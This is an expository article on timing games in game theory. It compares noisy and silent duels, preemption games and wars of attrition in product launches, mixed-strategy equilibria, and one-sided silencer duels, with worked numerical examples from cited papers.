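# Silent and noisy timing games, and the deployment of technology that rivals cannot see

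## Timing games and what a rival can see

In a timing game, each player decides when to act, and the best moment for one depends on when the others choose to act. Examples include two duellists walking towards each other with one bullet each, two firms deciding when to enter a new market, and two animals facing each other over a carcass until one gives up. *Equilibrium in Two-Player Non-Zero-Sum Dynkin Games in Continuous Time* (Laraki and Solan, 2018) studies the general two-player form, in which each player picks a time to stop. The payoffs depend on who stops first and when, with separate payoffs if both stop together or neither ever stops.

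The rules of a timing game specify what the players can see of one another. A firm that sees its rival launch can respond, but otherwise it has to guess whether the rival has launched.

### One launch each

Take two firms, A and B, that are developing products for the same new market. Each can launch once, in any of the next ten months, and each product improves steadily. A launch in month 1 has a 10% chance of catching on, a launch in month 2 has a 20% chance, and so on up to month 10, when success is certain. The first product to catch on takes the whole market. A firm whose launch fails is out. (In the theory of duels this curve is the accuracy function: the probability that a shot succeeds, as a function of when the player fires.)

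Without a rival, A would wait until month 10. Each month of waiting adds ten percentage points to A's chance of success but gives B another month to launch first. How long A should wait depends on B's hazard rate. A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If 20 of every 100 firms in B's position that have not yet launched do so in the next month, the hazard rate is 20% a month. If the rate stays at 20%, the chance that B has still not launched after five months is 0.8⁵, or about a third.

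For simplicity, this example assumes that any launch by B would succeed. In month 6, A can launch with a 60% chance of success, or wait a month for a 70% chance that counts only if B has not launched in the meantime. If B's hazard rate is *h*, waiting is worth 0.7 × (1 − *h*), which equals 0.6 when *h* is one seventh, about 14%. If *h* is higher than that, A should launch in month 6. Against a steady hazard of 20% a month, months 4 and 5 are equally good and better than any other date for A. Against a steady 10%, the same is true of months 9 and 10. A fairly modest error in A's estimate of B's hazard rate can therefore move A's best date by half the length of the game.

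### Wanting to be first and wanting to be second

This contest is a preemption game, in which each side wants to move before the other. *Caller Number Five and related timing games* (Park and Smith, 2008) defines a preemption game in terms of rank, as one in which having more predecessors hurts a player. Its simplest example is grab-the-dollar, in which a pot of money grows by one unit each period and either player can take it. Each player wants the pot to grow but also wants to be the one who takes it.

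In a war of attrition, each side does better when others move or give up first. The launch contest becomes one if customers are unfamiliar with this kind of product, because the first firm to launch then has to pay to teach them what it is for, while the second sells to people who already know. Each firm hopes the other will go first, and both lose sales while they wait. The biologist John Maynard Smith gave the war of attrition its first formal treatment in 1974, for animals fighting over prey.

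Depending on costs, the same market can produce either a race to be first or a waiting game. *The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe 2002) describes a model of product launches in which firms race when improving quality over time costs little, and wait for each other once monthly research costs pass a threshold. In other games, players want to be neither first nor last, as when a radio station gives tickets to the seventy-seventh caller. Park and Smith find that listeners then call in a trickle and, at some point, all at once, and that this rush starts early because everyone would like to call just ahead of it.

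### Strategies and equilibrium

A pure strategy is a complete plan in which the player never randomizes its choices, such as "launch in month 7", or "launch in month 7 unless B has launched and failed, in which case wait until month 10". A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

The launch contest may have no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. Suppose neither firm can see whether the other has launched, perhaps because both are selling to one large buyer that tests products privately. If B plans to launch in month 10, A does best to launch in month 9, with a 90% chance of winning. If A plans on month 9, B should choose month 8. This undercutting continues down to month 5. Against a rival who launches in month 5, launching in month 4 wins 40% of the time, while waiting until month 10 wins 50% of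 the time, because half of all month-5 launches fail. But if one firm waits until month 10, the other should choose month 9 and the undercutting starts again, so no pair of fixed months is an equilibrium.

In equilibrium, each player uses a mixed strategy, choosing when to move at random from a stated probability distribution. Park and Smith write this distribution as a function *G*(*t*), the probability that a player has moved by time *t*. Every date in the distribution must be equally good for the player, who would otherwise drop the worse ones. Laraki and Solan interpret the strategy as a single draw made at the outset and then carried out, and they point out that spreading a move over even a short interval keeps the other player from acting at the same moment. They also prove that, under mild conditions on the payoffs, every two-player game of this kind has an approximate equilibrium.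 For any positive amount, however small, there is a pair of randomized strategies from which neither player can gain more than that amount by deviating. With three players there may be no such equilibrium, even when the payoffs never change over time.

Companies do not choose launch dates at random, but the distribution can equally well describe what a rival believes. If B's date depends on internal details that A cannot observe, A faces a range of possible dates even if B did not randomize.

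In games where players can respond to one another, a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that a player would not carry out. Suppose B already sells a product and warns A that if A launches a newer one, B will give its own away for a year. If A stays out, B earns 5 million and A earns nothing. If A launches and B accepts it, each earns 2 million. If A launches and B carries out the threat, B loses 3 million and A loses 1 million. It is a Nash equilibrium for A to stay out and for B to plan to give its product away if A launches. A prefers earning nothing to losing 1 million, and B loses no money by making the threat because A never launches. But if A did launch, B would rather earn 2 million than lose 3 million, so it would not carry out the threat. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring each player's plan to be the best one from every point that play could reach,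 including points that nobody expects it to reach.

### Four things a rival may not see

B's threat depends on B seeing the launch, and a launch is only one of the things that can stay hidden.

A noisy move is one that the rival observes at once; a silent move is one that the rival does not observe when the player makes it. If launches are noisy and A has seen none from B by month 7, A knows that B has not launched yet. If launches are silent, A cannot tell whether B has already launched. The mathematician David Blackwell introduced the silent version of the duel. In a recollection reprinted in a 2003 classroom sheet, *David Blackwell and the Theory of Duels*, he explained that a duellist who has not been hit cannot tell whether his opponent has fired and missed or still has the bullet.

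A may instead see every launch without knowing how good B's product is. The hidden information is then readiness, meaning how far a player's own project has come, and A has to estimate B's hazard rate to judge how soon B will move. Hoppe's survey describes one 1992 model, by Hendricks, in which uncertainty about the rival's ability to innovate slows the first adoption of a new technology.

A may also not know whether B exists. *A Single-Shot Noisy Duel with Detection Uncertainty* has this structure on one side: Red sees Blue from the start, Blue discovers Red only at a random distance, and Red never learns when that has happened. Doubt about whether B exists lowers the hazard A should act on. If A thinks there is a 25% chance that B exists, and B would launch with a hazard of 20% a month if it does exist, then A faces a hazard of 5% a month. If launches are noisy and a month passes without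 one, the chance that B exists falls to about 21% and the hazard to about 4%, so A has reason to wait longer. If launches are silent, a quiet month gives A no evidence about whether B exists.

Finally, A may see B's launch but not its result. In the original contest this hardly matters. B has used its only launch, so A has no reason to hurry and waits until month 10 whether or not B succeeded. The result matters when it bears on A's own prospects, for instance when nobody knows whether customers want this kind of product. Hoppe describes a model by Mariotti in which the first adoption reveals a technology's quality to everyone, so each firm prefers the others to go first. Making results visible can therefore turn a race into a war of attrition.

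*A Short Solution to the Many-Player Silent Duel with Arbitrary Consolation Prize* (Alpern and Howard, 2018) analyses contests in which each competitor makes one attempt at a task, such as proving a theorem, and chooses its difficulty himself. He knows neither what the others are attempting nor whether they have succeeded.

### Silent moves and dates fixed in advance

A player cannot respond to a move it does not see. When all moves are silent, a plan is just a date, or a distribution over dates, with no "if B launches" clauses. Threats have no role either, because nothing could trigger them. This is why Park and Smith can use Nash equilibrium for silent games but need subgame perfection when players see each other's moves. A silent game is therefore much like one in which every player commits to a date at the start. Hoppe likewise notes that firms in Reinganum's 1981 model of technology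 adoption commit to dates at the start, which is equivalent to assuming that news of a rival's move takes infinitely long to arrive.

In a war of attrition, the outcome depends heavily on what a rival can see. Suppose the second firm to launch saves 12 million in customer education, and each month of waiting costs a firm 1 million.

If launches are silent, a firm that picks month *t* pays *t* million and collects the 12 million if its rival has already launched, which has probability *G*(*t*). Launching at once earns nothing, so all dates are equally good only if 12 × *G*(*t*) − *t* = 0 at every date. Therefore *G*(*t*) = *t*/12, and each firm picks its date uniformly at random over a year.

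If launches are noisy, a firm that sees its rival launch follows immediately, collects the 12 million and stops paying. Waiting another month costs 1 million and brings in 12 million with a probability equal to the rival's hazard rate. The cost equals the expected gain when the hazard rate is one twelfth, about 8% a month. The rate stays at that level for as long as both firms wait, and there is no final date.

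In the silent game the first launch comes after 4 months on average and the second after 8. In the noisy game both come after 6 months on average, so visibility delays the first launch and hastens the second. In both games the two firms together spend, on average, the entire 12 million on waiting. Preemption can reverse the effect on the first launch. In the adoption games that economists built in the 1980s, letting firms see and respond to each other makes the first move come earlier.

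Still, a firm that moves silently is not committed to its date and can change it until it moves. If its engineers find a fault in month 5, it can postpone, which a firm with a binding contract cannot do. The difference disappears only if no news arrives during the game.

For a commitment to affect a rival, the rival must also know about it. Alpern and Howard solve a version of the silent launch contest in which the firms can launch at any moment, not just once a month. Each firm has about a 41% chance of winning the market, and in the remaining 17% of cases both launches fail. If A publicly commits to launching when its chance of success reaches 49%, B can launch earlier and win less than 49% of the time, or wait until its product is finished and win the 51% of the time that A fails. B therefore waits, and both firms do better than under mutual secrecy. The gain comes entirely from B knowing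 A's date, so A would gain nothing by committing in secret.

### From duels to markets

BlackPast, an online encyclopedia of African American history, records that Blackwell spent the summers of 1948 to 1950 at the RAND Corporation, a California research organisation that worked for the US military, studying duels with the statistician Meyer Girshick and others. By Blackwell's account, a conversation raised the question of when two people should shoot if they advance on each other with one bullet each. He recalled that the theory "took us about a day". He then thought of giving them silent guns, which turned out to be mathematically much more interesting.

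Bellman and Blackwell (1949), in *A Bomber-Fighter Duel*, studied a fighter with a single burst of rockets attacking a bomber that defends itself by firing intermittently. Shapley (1949), in *Note on Duels with Continuous Firing*, proved that players do not need mixed strategies in certain duels where the rate of fire can vary continuously. Alpern and Howard date the main period of this work to 1948–1952 and note that some of the memoranda were declassified only later. In 1959 Samuel Karlin's textbook applied the silent duel to two publishers deciding when to offer an author a contract. Each wants to make an offer before the other does, but not before the book is far enough along for the author to be interested.

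Economists took up timing in earnest in the 1980s, with work on patent races and the adoption of new technology. They also changed the payoffs from those of the classic duel, where one side's gain is the other's loss and so haste cannot hurt both. A firm that adopts a technology second still has a business, and two firms that rush to adopt first can both end up poorer than if one had been able to promise to wait.

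## The duel with audible shots and the duel with silent ones

Two duellists, A and B, start far apart at time 0 and walk towards each other until they meet at time 1. Each has one bullet. A shot fired at time *t* hits with probability *p*(*t*) for A and *q*(*t*) for B. Both functions rise continuously from 0 at the start to 1 at the meeting point, and both players know them. Whoever hits first wins 1 and the other loses 1. If both miss, or both hit at the same instant, each gets 0.

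One player's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum and it is enough to state A's payoff. The value of such a game is the average payoff that A can guarantee whatever B does, and that B can prevent A from exceeding. A strategy that guarantees a player the value is optimal.

### What happens after a miss

Suppose A plans to fire at time *x* and B at a later time *y*. A hits and wins with probability *p*(*x*). If A misses and B heard the shot, B knows that A's gun is empty, so B keeps walking and fires at time 1, when a hit is certain. If A misses and B heard nothing, B fires at *y* as planned and hits with probability *q*(*y*). The same reasoning applies with the roles reversed if B fires first.

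| Who fires first | A's payoff in the noisy duel | A's payoff in the silent duel |
|---|---|---|
| A, at *x* | *p*(*x*) − (1 − *p*(*x*)) = 2*p*(*x*) − 1 | *p*(*x*) − (1 − *p*(*x*)) × *q*(*y*) |
| Both, at *x* | *p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*) | *p*(*x*) − *q*(*x*) |
| B, at *y* | 1 − 2*q*(*y*) | −*q*(*y*) + (1 − *q*(*y*)) × *p*(*x*) |

*Duel*, Yanovskaya's entry in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics*, gives both payoff functions in a common form. They differ only in the accuracy of the survivor's reply, which is the best accuracy still available if the guns are noisy and the accuracy at the survivor's planned firing date if they are silent. In the noisy duel, the later of the two planned dates does not affect the payoff, because the player who chose it never carries out that plan.

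### The noisy duel

*Three Way Duels* (Ha 2019), a bachelor's thesis at Delft, works through a case in which A is the better shot. Early on, A would hit with probability 1/5 and B with probability 1/6. A wins with probability 1/5 if A fires and 5/6 if B fires, so A would much rather B fired first. Later, when their accuracies are 1/2 and 3/10, A wins with probability 1/2 by firing but 7/10 if B fires, so A should still wait. When the accuracies reach 3/5 and 2/5, A wins with probability 3/5 whoever shoots, and A should fire.

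In general, both players should fire at the time *T* when *p*(*T*) + *q*(*T*) = 1. There is exactly one such time, since the sum rises steadily from 0 to 2. At *T* the three noisy payoffs in the table all equal *p*(*T*) − *q*(*T*), which is the value of the game.

Suppose A plans to fire at *T*, or at time 1 if B has already fired and missed. If B fires before *T*, B's accuracy is lower than it would be at *T*, so A gets more than the value. If B fires at *T* or later, A gets exactly the value. B can use the same plan to keep A from getting more than the value, so the plan is optimal for both.

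Firing before *T* hurts A because 2*p*(*t*) − 1 is then below the value. If A plans to fire after *T* and B fires at *T*, A still gets the value. But if B notices the plan, B can also wait a little past *T* and fire just before A would have. B is more accurate by then than at *T*, so A gets less than the value.

If both players hit with probability *t*, they fire at *t* = 1/2 and the value of the game is 0. If A hits with probability *t* and B with probability *t*², B is the less accurate shot until *t* = 1. In this case both fire at about *t* = 0.62, where *t* + *t*² = 1, and A's average payoff is √5 − 2, or about 0.24. A can wait longer because B is less dangerous early on. Both players fire at the same moment, however unequal their skill.

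### Why a silent duellist needs a random date

If the guns are silent and both players hit with probability *t* at time *t*, A's plan from the noisy duel reduces to firing at time 1/2. A rival who knows this can fire a moment earlier. The rival then hits half the time and loses only if the early shot misses and A's shot hits, which happens a quarter of the time. Ha calculates that A loses 1/4 on average.

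No other fixed date is safe. If A always fires at time *s*, B gains *s*² by firing just before, or 1 − 2*s* by waiting until the end, and at least one of these is positive. A's best fixed date is about 0.41, but B still gains about 0.17 if B knows it.

This argument relies on B being able to fire very slightly earlier. In the classroom duel in *David Blackwell and the Theory of Duels*, the players can fire only at whole seconds from 1 to 6, with accuracy rising by a sixth each second. Firing after 3 seconds is then safe even with silent guns, because an opponent who undercuts it must give up at least a sixth in accuracy. A shot after 2 seconds only breaks even against one after 3. With seven or more equally spaced dates, undercutting gives up less accuracy and no single date is safe.

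In continuous time, A must choose a date at random and give no single date positive probability, because B could act just before that date. Ha, following Karlin's textbook, derives the right distribution with calculus, but a slightly different derivation makes it easier to see where the numbers come from.

Suppose B fires at time *t* and A's random date is *s*. If A fires earlier, B's payoff is −*s* + (1 − *s*)*t*, which equals *t* − *s* − *st*. If A fires later, B's payoff is *t* − (1 − *t*)*s*, which equals *t* − *s* + *st*. The two payoffs differ only in the sign of *st*.

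Let *M* be A's average date. Because accuracy equals time in this example, *M* is also the probability that A's shot is on target. Let *H*(*t*) be the part of that probability that comes from shots before *t*. Averaging over A's dates, B's payoff is

*t* − *M* + *t* × (*M* − 2*H*(*t*)).

The game is symmetric, so its value is 0, and every date that B might sensibly choose has to earn exactly 0. Setting the expression to zero gives

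*H*(*t*) = (1 + *M*)/2 − *M*/(2*t*).

The range of dates has to run up to time 1, because once A has certainly fired, B gains accuracy by waiting and risks nothing. At time 1 all of A's shots lie in the past, so *H*(1) = *M*, and the equation gives *M* = 1/2. It then becomes *H*(*t*) = 3/4 − 1/(4*t*), which is zero at *t* = 1/3. That is the earliest date A ever uses. Finally, *H* grows at the rate *t* × *f*(*t*), where *f* is the density of A's dates, meaning the probability per unit of time of choosing a date near *t*. The rate is 1/(4*t*²), so

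*f*(*t*) = 1/(4*t*³) for *t* between 1/3 and 1.

The density adds up to 1 over this range, as it should.

Against this strategy, B is as likely to win as to lose when firing at any date from 1/3 onwards. Ha calculates that both chances are (1 + *t*)/4 for a shot at date *t*. A shot at 1/3 wins a third of the time, loses a third of the time and otherwise ends in a draw. A shot at 1/2 wins 3/8 of the time and loses 3/8 of the time. A player who waits until the end wins half the time and loses the other half.

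If B fires at a time *t* before 1/3, B is sure to shoot first. B hits with probability *t*, and after a miss faces a shot that hits half the time. B's expected payoff is therefore *t* − (1 − *t*)/2, or (3*t* − 1)/2, which is negative. At time 1/4, it is −1/8.

The random strategy protects A, but it earns only 0 on average against a rival who always fires silently at 1/2. A could beat that rival by firing just before 1/2, but another rival could then beat A by firing slightly earlier still. With the noisy strategy, A does gain from some of a rival's mistakes, earning an average of 0.4 if the rival fires at 0.3.

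### The two duels compared

For two players whose accuracy is *t*, the results are:

| | Noisy | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest date at which a player fires | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Median date of a player's shot | 1/2 | 0.447 |
| Average date of a player's shot | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average date of the first shot in the duel | 1/2 | 5/12 (about 0.417) |

Silent duellists vary when they fire, but each still fires at 1/2 on average, as in the noisy duel. The density of firing times falls from 6.75 at time 1/3 to 0.25 at time 1, so a silent duellist fires before 1/2 in 62.5% of cases and after 0.75 in about 10%. Because firing times vary, the first shot tends to come before 1/2, earlier than in the noisy duel. Silent duels also end undecided less often. Both players miss in a quarter of them, whereas two noisy duellists who both fire at 1/2 either both hit or both miss half the time.

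The average accuracy of a shot is the same in both duels because a player can always hold fire until the end and win exactly when the rival misses. In a fair game this has to earn 0, so the rival has to hit exactly half the time. The average date of a shot can still differ. If both players' accuracy is *t*², the noisy shot comes at 0.707, while the silent one can come as early as 0.577 and comes at 0.699 on average. If their accuracy is √*t*, which rises quickly at first, the noisy shot comes at 0.25 and the silent one at 0.275 on average. Silence therefore makes the average date slightly earlier in the first case and slightly later in the second, while the earliest possible date becomes earlier in both.

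Ha also considers duellists who have to reload and cannot fire before some time *b*. With silent guns, the solution is unchanged if *b* is at most 1/3, and both players fire at *b* if it is more than 1/2. Between those limits, each player fires at *b* with probability (3*b* − 1)/(2*b*²), and otherwise waits until *b*/(2 − 3*b*) and then uses the same density as before. When *b* is 0.4, a player fires immediately 62.5% of the time and otherwise waits until at least 0.5. Noisy duellists with the same *b* would wait until 0.5. The silent solution fits the general result in the summary of RAND's *On Games of Timing*, that a symmetric game has a unique optimal strategy, either a density from some point up to 1 or such a density together with a jump at the start.

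### More than one bullet

When each player has several noisy bullets, they can solve the duel by working backwards from the last ones. An online notebook that is also called *Duel* does this for equally skilled players, A with *m* bullets and B with *n*. A miss turns the duel into a smaller one whose solution the players already know. With two bullets against one, a miss by A leaves an even duel, and a miss by B leaves A certain to win. If the accuracy is *x*, A wins with probability *x* + (1 − *x*)/2 by firing and 1 − *x* by letting B fire, and these are equal at *x* = 1/3. In general, the first shot comes when accuracy reaches 1/(*m* + *n*), and A wins with probability *m*/(*m* + *n*). The backward method also works when payoffs are not zero-sum. In *Nonantagonistic noisy duels of discrete type with an arbitrary number of actions* (2007), each player's plan after a shot is the plan for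 a duel with one bullet fewer.

Silent duellists learn nothing from a miss, so they have to plan all their shots at the outset. Restrepo's doctoral thesis under Karlin, *Optimal Decisions with Applications to Tactical Problems* (1955), proved that a class of games including silent duels has solutions, and described some of the optimal strategies completely. *Silent Duels Parsing the Construction* (2019) goes through Restrepo's published solution for players with any number of bullets and different accuracy functions.

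In outline, a player holds fire until some first date and divides the remaining time into consecutive intervals, one for each bullet. The player fires one bullet in each interval, at a random date independent of the others. If the player's accuracy is *P* and the opponent's is *Q*, the density within an interval is proportional to *Q*′(*t*)/(*Q*(*t*)² × *P*(*t*)), where *Q*′ is the rate at which *Q* is rising. The density jumps upwards at the start of each of the opponent's intervals. In some duels, for example when the opponent has fewer bullets, a player keeps the last bullet for time 1 with positive probability. Restrepo builds the strategy backwards from the last interval.

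In the silent duel, when both sides have the same number of bullets and the same accuracy function, the firing intervals begin at accuracies 1/3, 1/5, 1/7, 1/9 and so on, counting back from the last bullet. With four bullets each, a player fires the first between accuracies 1/9 and 1/7, the second between 1/7 and 1/5, the third between 1/5 and 1/3, and the last between 1/3 and 1. These shots have average accuracies of 1/8, 1/6, 1/4 and 1/2. In the noisy duel, the next shot comes at these same accuracies when the two players have eight, six, four and two bullets left between them, respectively.

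Silence also affects the timing of the first shot less when players have more bullets. With one bullet each, the first silent shot can come at an accuracy of 1/3, while the first noisy shot comes at 1/2. With four each, the figures are 1/9 and 1/8. This fits a result in *Asymptotic properties of discrete duels* (Kimeldorf and Lang, 1978), which gives nearly optimal nonrandom strategies for players with many bullets, whether the guns are silent, noisy or one of each.

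### Unequal skill

In the noisy duel, the rule *p*(*t*) + *q*(*t*) = 1 allows for unequal skill. In the silent duel, players of unequal skill use different strategies. Each player's density must make the opponent indifferent between firing times, so its formula includes the opponent's accuracy. Ha notes that, for some accuracy functions, a player may never fire, hoping that the opponent misses.

When A's accuracy is *t* and B's is *t*², each player's indifference condition implies that both start firing at about 0.48 in the silent duel. B, the poorer shot, waits until time 1 with a probability of about 7%. On average, A fires at 0.62 and B at 0.65, compared with 0.62 for both in the noisy duel. A's average payoff is about 0.25, up from 0.24 in the noisy duel, so silence helps the better shot in this case, but only a little.

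### When two misses are worse than a draw

In the classic duel, two misses give each player 0, which is equivalent to an even chance of winning or losing. In the launch contest, two failures leave both sides with nothing. Alpern and Howard cover both cases with one formula. If two players who miss share the prize, the formula gives the density 1/(4*t*³) again. If they get nothing, the density is about 0.414/*t*³. Players then have more reason to avoid missing, so the earliest date moves from 1/3 to 0.414 and the average date from 0.5 to 0.586.

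This change in the prize has much less effect under the noisy rules. After one player misses, the other waits and succeeds for certain, so somebody wins unless both fire at the same instant and miss. One player still fires at 1/2, and each wins half the time. Silence now delays the average shot and lowers each player's chance of winning from 50% to the 41% of the silent launch contest. The first silent shot comes at 0.505 on average, slightly later than the noisy one. Most of the shift to earlier shots in the zero-sum duel therefore depends on how the players value a double miss.

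*Stochastic Marksmanship Contest Games with Random Termination* (Saito and Dohi, 2015) surveys contests that also reward only a hit but may end without warning at a random time. Suppose a shot at time *t* has accuracy *t*, and the contest is equally likely to end at any time from 0 to 1. A lone marksman would fire at 1/2, since later shots are more accurate but more likely to come too late. With a silent rival, firing times are spread from about 0.23 to 0.5, according to formulas in the survey that come from earlier work by Teraoka.

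If shots are noisy, a player whose rival has missed waits only until 1/2, and firing first becomes as good as firing second at time 1/4. Teraoka's solution is a family of equilibria in which players can spread their firing dates over any range between 1/4 and 1/2, so players may be unable to predict one another's dates even though they hear every shot. Equilibria with later starting dates are better for both players, so it matters more which one they expect than it does in a zero-sum duel, where every equilibrium gives A the same average payoff.

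### When players misjudge each other

Both solutions assume that each player knows how good a shot the other is. Suppose, in the noisy duel, that A's accuracy is *t* and B's is *t*², but A thinks B's is also *t*. A then fires at 1/2 when 0.62 would have been best, and if B holds fire, A's average payoff falls from 0.24 to 0. The opposite mistake can lose A just as much. If B's accuracy is really *t* but A thinks it is *t*², A plans to wait until 0.62. B can fire just before that, and A's average payoff is then −0.24, when A could have guaranteed 0.

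The notebook *Duel* deals with a different kind of ignorance, about whether the guns are loaded. Each gun holds a live round with some known probability and otherwise a blank, and the duellists do not know which they have. Both kinds of round make a noise, and if nobody hits, each player has an even chance of winning the hand-to-hand fight that follows. If the two guns hold live rounds with probabilities *r* and *s*, the first shot comes at accuracy

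(*r* + *s*)/(2*rs* + *r* + *s*).

When both guns are certainly loaded, the players wait to fire until their chance of hitting is 1/2. That threshold rises to 0.6 if A's gun is certainly loaded and B's is loaded half the time, to 2/3 if each gun is loaded half the time, and to 0.91 if each is loaded 10% of the time. Even though both players hear every shot, a player risks less by waiting when the rival is less likely to have a loaded gun.

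## When only one side is silent, and other partly heard duels

Suppose that A has a silencer and B does not, and that both players know this. Each player hits with probability *t* when firing at time *t*. If B misses, A hears the shot and can wait until time 1, when it is certain to hit. If A misses, B does not hear the shot and still fires at its planned time. When A plans to fire at *x* and B at *y*, A's payoff is *x* − (1 − *x*)*y* if A fires first, as in the silent duel, and 1 − 2*y* if B fires first, as in the noisy duel.

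### The silent player's dates

If B is about to fire at time *t*, A earns *t*² by firing just before and 1 − 2*t* by letting B go first. The two payoffs are equal at *t* = √2 − 1, or about 0.414, and before then A prefers to let B fire first. In the noisy duel, the corresponding payoffs are equal at *t* = 1/2. In the silent duel, firing just before the rival is always better.

A can guarantee 0 by always firing at 1/2. Any other fixed date guarantees less, because B can either fire just before it or wait until the end. A does better by choosing a date at random between *a* and 1, with a density *f* that makes B's expected payoff the same at every date in that range.

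Consider what happens if B delays its shot slightly beyond *t*. A might fire in the meantime, which raises A's payoff from 1 − 2*t* to *t*². Against this, B's shot becomes more accurate. That costs A 1 per unit of time if A has already fired and missed, and 2 per unit of time if A has not yet fired. B is indifferent when the two effects cancel:

(*t*² + 2*t* − 1) × *f*(*t*) = P(A has fired and missed) + 2 × P(A has not fired).

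As *t* rises, the right-hand side falls at the rate (1 + *t*) × *f*(*t*). Only densities proportional to (*t*² + 2*t* − 1)^(−3/2) satisfy this. At *a*, the right-hand side equals 2 because A has not fired yet, so the constant of proportionality is 2√(*a*² + 2*a* − 1). The density then integrates to 1 only if *a*² + 4*a* − 2 = 0, so *a* = √6 − 2, or about 0.449.

If B fires at *a*, B is sure to fire first, and A's payoff is 1 − 2*a* = 5 − 2√6, or about 0.101. A gets the same payoff if B fires at any later time, since B is indifferent between these times, and more if B fires earlier. Teraoka (2012), in *決闘のゲーム理論* (*The Game Theory of Duels*), gives the same solution, but the printed exact expression for the value is missing a 2.

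Half of A's dates fall between 0.449 and 0.501, and the rest are spread thinly up to time 1. The average date is 0.551.

### The heard player's strategy

B waits until time 1 with probability *a*/(2 + *a*), or about 18%, and otherwise draws its firing time from the same density as A. If B never waited, A could fire at 0.449 and earn 0.146 on average. Waiting makes an early shot riskier for A, because if A misses, B is certain to hit at time 1.

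A never plans to wait until time 1, since it will do so anyway if it hears B miss. Teraoka notes that, for all accuracy functions, only the player whose shot can be heard ever plans to fire at time 1 with positive probability. The value is then 1 − 2*q*(*a*), where *q* is B's accuracy function and *a* is the earliest time at which either player fires.

For years, theorists had solved this duel only for the accuracy function *t*. In 1974, Styszynski solved it for general accuracy functions, with any number of bullets for the silent player and one for the noisy player. According to Teraoka, further generalization was still largely open in 2012.

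### What the silencer is worth

A's advantage of 0.101 is its chance of winning minus its chance of losing. Under optimal play A wins about 51% of the time and B about 41%, and both miss in the remaining 8%.

| Accuracy *t* for both | Both heard | Only B heard | Both silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's average payoff | 0 | 0.101 | 0 |
| Earliest date of a shot | 0.5 | 0.449 | 0.333 |
| A's average planned date | 0.5 | 0.551 | 0.5 |
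| B's average planned date | 0.5 | 0.633 | 0.5 |
| Average date of the first shot | 0.5 | 0.502 | 0.417 |
| Duels with no winner | 50% | 8% | 25% |

A gains 0.101 by silencing its own gun in a noisy duel, and the same amount by becoming able to hear B in a silent duel. If each player could openly choose whether to fit a silencer, both would fit one, because it helps whatever the rival chooses. Each would then have an average payoff of 0 again.

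Compared with the noisy duel, secrecy on both sides brings the first shot forward, but secrecy on one side leaves its timing almost unchanged. When only A's gun is silent, both players plan to fire later than in either symmetric duel. A can wait because it will hear B miss, while B sometimes has to wait because it will not hear A miss.

### Shots that a rival may or may not hear

In *A Single-Bullet Duel with Uncertain Information Available to the Duelists*, Teraoka (1979) supposes that an umpire hands out the bullets and neither player knows whether its own is silent or noisy. The payoffs are then a weighted mixture of the silent and noisy payoffs.

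If each shot goes unheard with probability *u*, the earliest firing date is (2 − *u*)/(4 − *u*), which falls from 1/2 to 1/3 as *u* rises from 0 to 1. The players must randomize whenever *u* is positive, but when *u* is small their firing dates hardly vary. The figures below follow from Teraoka's solution for accuracy *t*.

| Chance that a shot goes unheard | Earliest date | Median date | Date by which 90% of shots come |
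|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 100% | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The players' average date is 1/2 in every row. A duel with 90% reliable hearing is close to a noisy duel, although a few shots still come much later.

If B's shots are always heard and A's go unheard with probability *u*, A's average payoff is 1 − 2*a*, where *a* = (√(4 + 2*u*) − 2)/*u*. A silencer that works half the time gives A an average payoff of 0.056, slightly more than half of what a perfect one gives, and one that works 10% of the time gives 0.012.

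Whether players can hear each other's shots can also change during the duel. *A game of timing which shifts stochastically* (1990) studies a non-zero-sum duel in which both players' bullets change from noisy to silent at a random time. It also considers a change at a fixed time, but derives an equilibrium for the fixed-time version only in special cases.

The zero-sum duel with accuracy *t* is easier to solve if both players know in advance when the guns will become silent. If the switch comes after 1/2, they fire at 1/2, as in a noisy duel. If it comes before 1/3, they use the silent solution. If it comes between those dates, nobody wants to fire while the rival can still hear a miss, so the solution is the same as for duellists who have to reload: each player either fires as soon as the silencers start working or holds back for a while. Secrecy that begins on a known date can therefore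 cause a rush on that date, even though accuracy does not jump then.

### A rival who may have no bullet

Teraoka (1981), in *Silent-Noisy Duel with Uncertain Existence of the Shot*, returns to the duel in which only A has a silencer, but allows either gun to be empty. Players know the probability that each gun is loaded but not whether their own is, so they plan as if it is. An empty gun makes no sound, so if A hears nothing, B may be waiting or may have no bullet.

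Doubt about whether the guns are loaded never makes the earliest shot come sooner. If each gun holds a bullet half the time, the earliest possible shot moves from 0.449 to 0.544, and A's advantage falls from 0.101 to about 0.013.

Suppose instead that A, the silent player, certainly has a bullet and only B's is in doubt. As long as the chance that B has a bullet is at least about 69%, A plays as if B were certainly armed. This is because A randomizes to keep an armed B indifferent between dates, and B's preference between dates matters only if B is armed. Below 69%, A sometimes holds its shot until time 1, which it never plans to do against an opponent certain to be armed. If B has a bullet half the time, A waits until time 1 in about 24% of duels and otherwise fires no earlier than 0.512.

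### Keeping an empty gun secret

A silencer hides the sound of a shot, but a player's behaviour may still reveal that it has fired. *A Two-Versus-One Silent Duel with Equal Accuracy Functions Under Arbitrary Motion* (Kurisu, 2004) studies a player with two silent bullets who can walk forwards and backwards, facing an opponent with one silent bullet who stands still. After missing twice, the moving player wants to retreat out of range, but if it retreated only then, the opponent would know that it had no bullets left.

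In Kurisu's strategy, the player repeatedly advances and retreats, going slightly further each time and firing only while advancing. The player retreats after an advance whether or not it has fired, so the opponent cannot infer from a retreat that the gun is empty. Kurisu builds this strategy from a simpler game, in which the player cannot retreat but is safe once it has fired its two bullets and missed with both. That game is worth 0.364 to this player, who fires both bullets together about 42% of the time.

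### Many silent players

Alpern and Howard extend the silent contest to any number of equally skilled players. In their research-tournament version, the player who solves the hardest problem wins a prize of 1, and attempting an easier problem corresponds to firing later. If everyone fails, each player receives a consolation prize *c*.

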